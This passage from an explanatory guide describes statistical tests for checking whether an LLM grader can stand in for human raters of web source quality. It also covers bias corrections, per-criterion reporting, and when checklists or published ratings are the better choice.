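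For example, Ana rates the heat-pump paper's reliability 2, while Ben, Chloe and the model each rate it 3. The test first compares Ana's score and the model's with those of Ben and Chloe, and the model's is closer. It then compares Ben's score and the model's with those of Ana and Chloe. Ben and the model gave the same score, so they tie, which counts for both. The test does the same for Chloe, then repeats all three comparisons for every other page.

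Suppose that, over 100 pages, the model is closer than Ana on 15, Ana is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The model is then at least as good as Ana on 80 pages, and she is at least as good as the model on 85. Because the model is much cheaper, it gets an allowance and doesn't have to beat her outright. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. A statistical test then checks whether the model's 80% is significantly above Ana's 85% minus the allowance.

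If the results for Ben and Chloe are similar, the model passes with an allowance of 0.2 but narrowly fails with 0.15, after a correction for three comparisons. To pass overall, the model must win against at least half the raters. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 pages.

In the original experiments, nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3, so researchers should choose the allowance before they see the scores. They also need to report how well the human raters agreed with each other, because a model passes more easily when the raters are careless.

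Skewed scores can also make this test misleading. In one dataset, experts gave the top score 89% of the time when rating whether summaries were consistent with the original text. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, was at least as good as a typical expert on 87% of the summaries, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all four qualities in the dataset, Mistral's scores correlated only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment that gives more weight to rare scores, and also publishing weighted kappa would reveal the problem.

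The original test requires the same people to score many of the same pages. This is awkward for a large web study, where ten people might each score a different part of the sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. It needs at least three human scores per page, but they can come from different people for each page.

The newer test draws a random sample of the pages, with repeats allowed, and takes three human scores for each. It measures how well the scores agree, replaces one score per page with the model's, and measures agreement again. It repeats these steps hundreds of times. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement adds less than 10% to the disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

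Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasiveness. The researchers could check the verdicts on one image dataset because it had known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

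In simulations, the new test also made better decisions than the old one. The team includes all three researchers who proposed the old test, so it isn't promoting a rival to someone else's work. But none of the datasets covers web source quality. The new test also means little when people barely agree, because a model that answers at random can pass if human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

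Neither test checks whether the raters are right. If the Tarrowby Courier fooled all three people, a model that it also fooled would pass.

### Reporting each criterion alone

A grader can pass on one criterion and fail on another, so the results for each criterion need to be reported separately. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, most models passed on the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on fluency and consistency. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

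An invented report for one criterion might read:

*Reliability, 200 test pages. Same score as the human majority: 71% (margin 6 points). Within one point: 94%. Weighted kappa: 0.66, compared with 0.72 between two people. Average error: 0.2 points too generous. "Cannot tell": 8% for the model, 14% for people.*

Reporting both exact and near matches helps. When *Autorubric* rated invented chatbot conversations on a scale for each of four qualities, such as helpfulness, it matched the reference score exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. The gap between the two "cannot tell" rates in the invented report would also be worth investigating, because the model may be giving scores where people saw too little evidence.

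Studies that use the grader to estimate the share of good pages need one more correction. Suppose a score of 4 or 5 counts as reliable, and the human scores show that the grader accepts 90% of reliable pages and correctly rejects 70% of unreliable ones. If it accepts 60% of the pages that a search system cites, the true share is

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for bias in this way and giving a confidence interval. The correction can go wrong when researchers use the same error rates for two systems they are comparing. Suppose a second system cites more famous sites, and the grader rejects only 50% of its unreliable pages because the sites' names raise the ratings. If the grader again accepts 60% of the pages, the two systems' raw scores would tie, even though only 25% of the second system's pages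 are reliable, compared with 50% of the first's.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models that had answered the same biology questions. Applying the same correction for judge error to both models reversed their ranking, putting the less accurate one ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system. For web sources, this means having people score a sample of the pages each system cites.

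### When a published rating or a checklist is better

Building and checking a grader is unnecessary if a suitable human rating already exists. For a study of which established news outlets chatbots cite, NewsGuard's ratings are usually better than a new grader because they reflect an outlet's record over time. They are much less useful for a single page on an unrated site, such as the magnesium post.

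A yes-or-no checklist is better when the decision is yes or no, or when the evidence is plainly visible. Someone screening out dangerous shops could ask whether the page claims without proof to be the only official seller, or whether it asks for a password. Both questions are based on warning signs that Guerra and colleagues had people and models look for. A "yes" is easy to check and explain to the shop's owner, unlike the difference between a 2 and a 3 for reliability.

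Fewer options can also raise agreement, as they did for the Italian news articles. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared two and three options for grading AI-written research reports. F1 between people and models was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with a middle option for partial success. Some of this gap arises because two options are easier to match by chance than three. Still, the middle option is worth having only if someone will treat a partly reliable page differently from a good or a bad one.

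A checklist can't replace the five-point scale for ranking pages that all meet the basic requirements. The hospital leaflet and the anonymous blog would both get a "yes" for accuracy and a "no" for selling anything. A researcher could use their clarity scores of 5 and 3 to choose which one to give to a worried patient or homeowner without further explanation.
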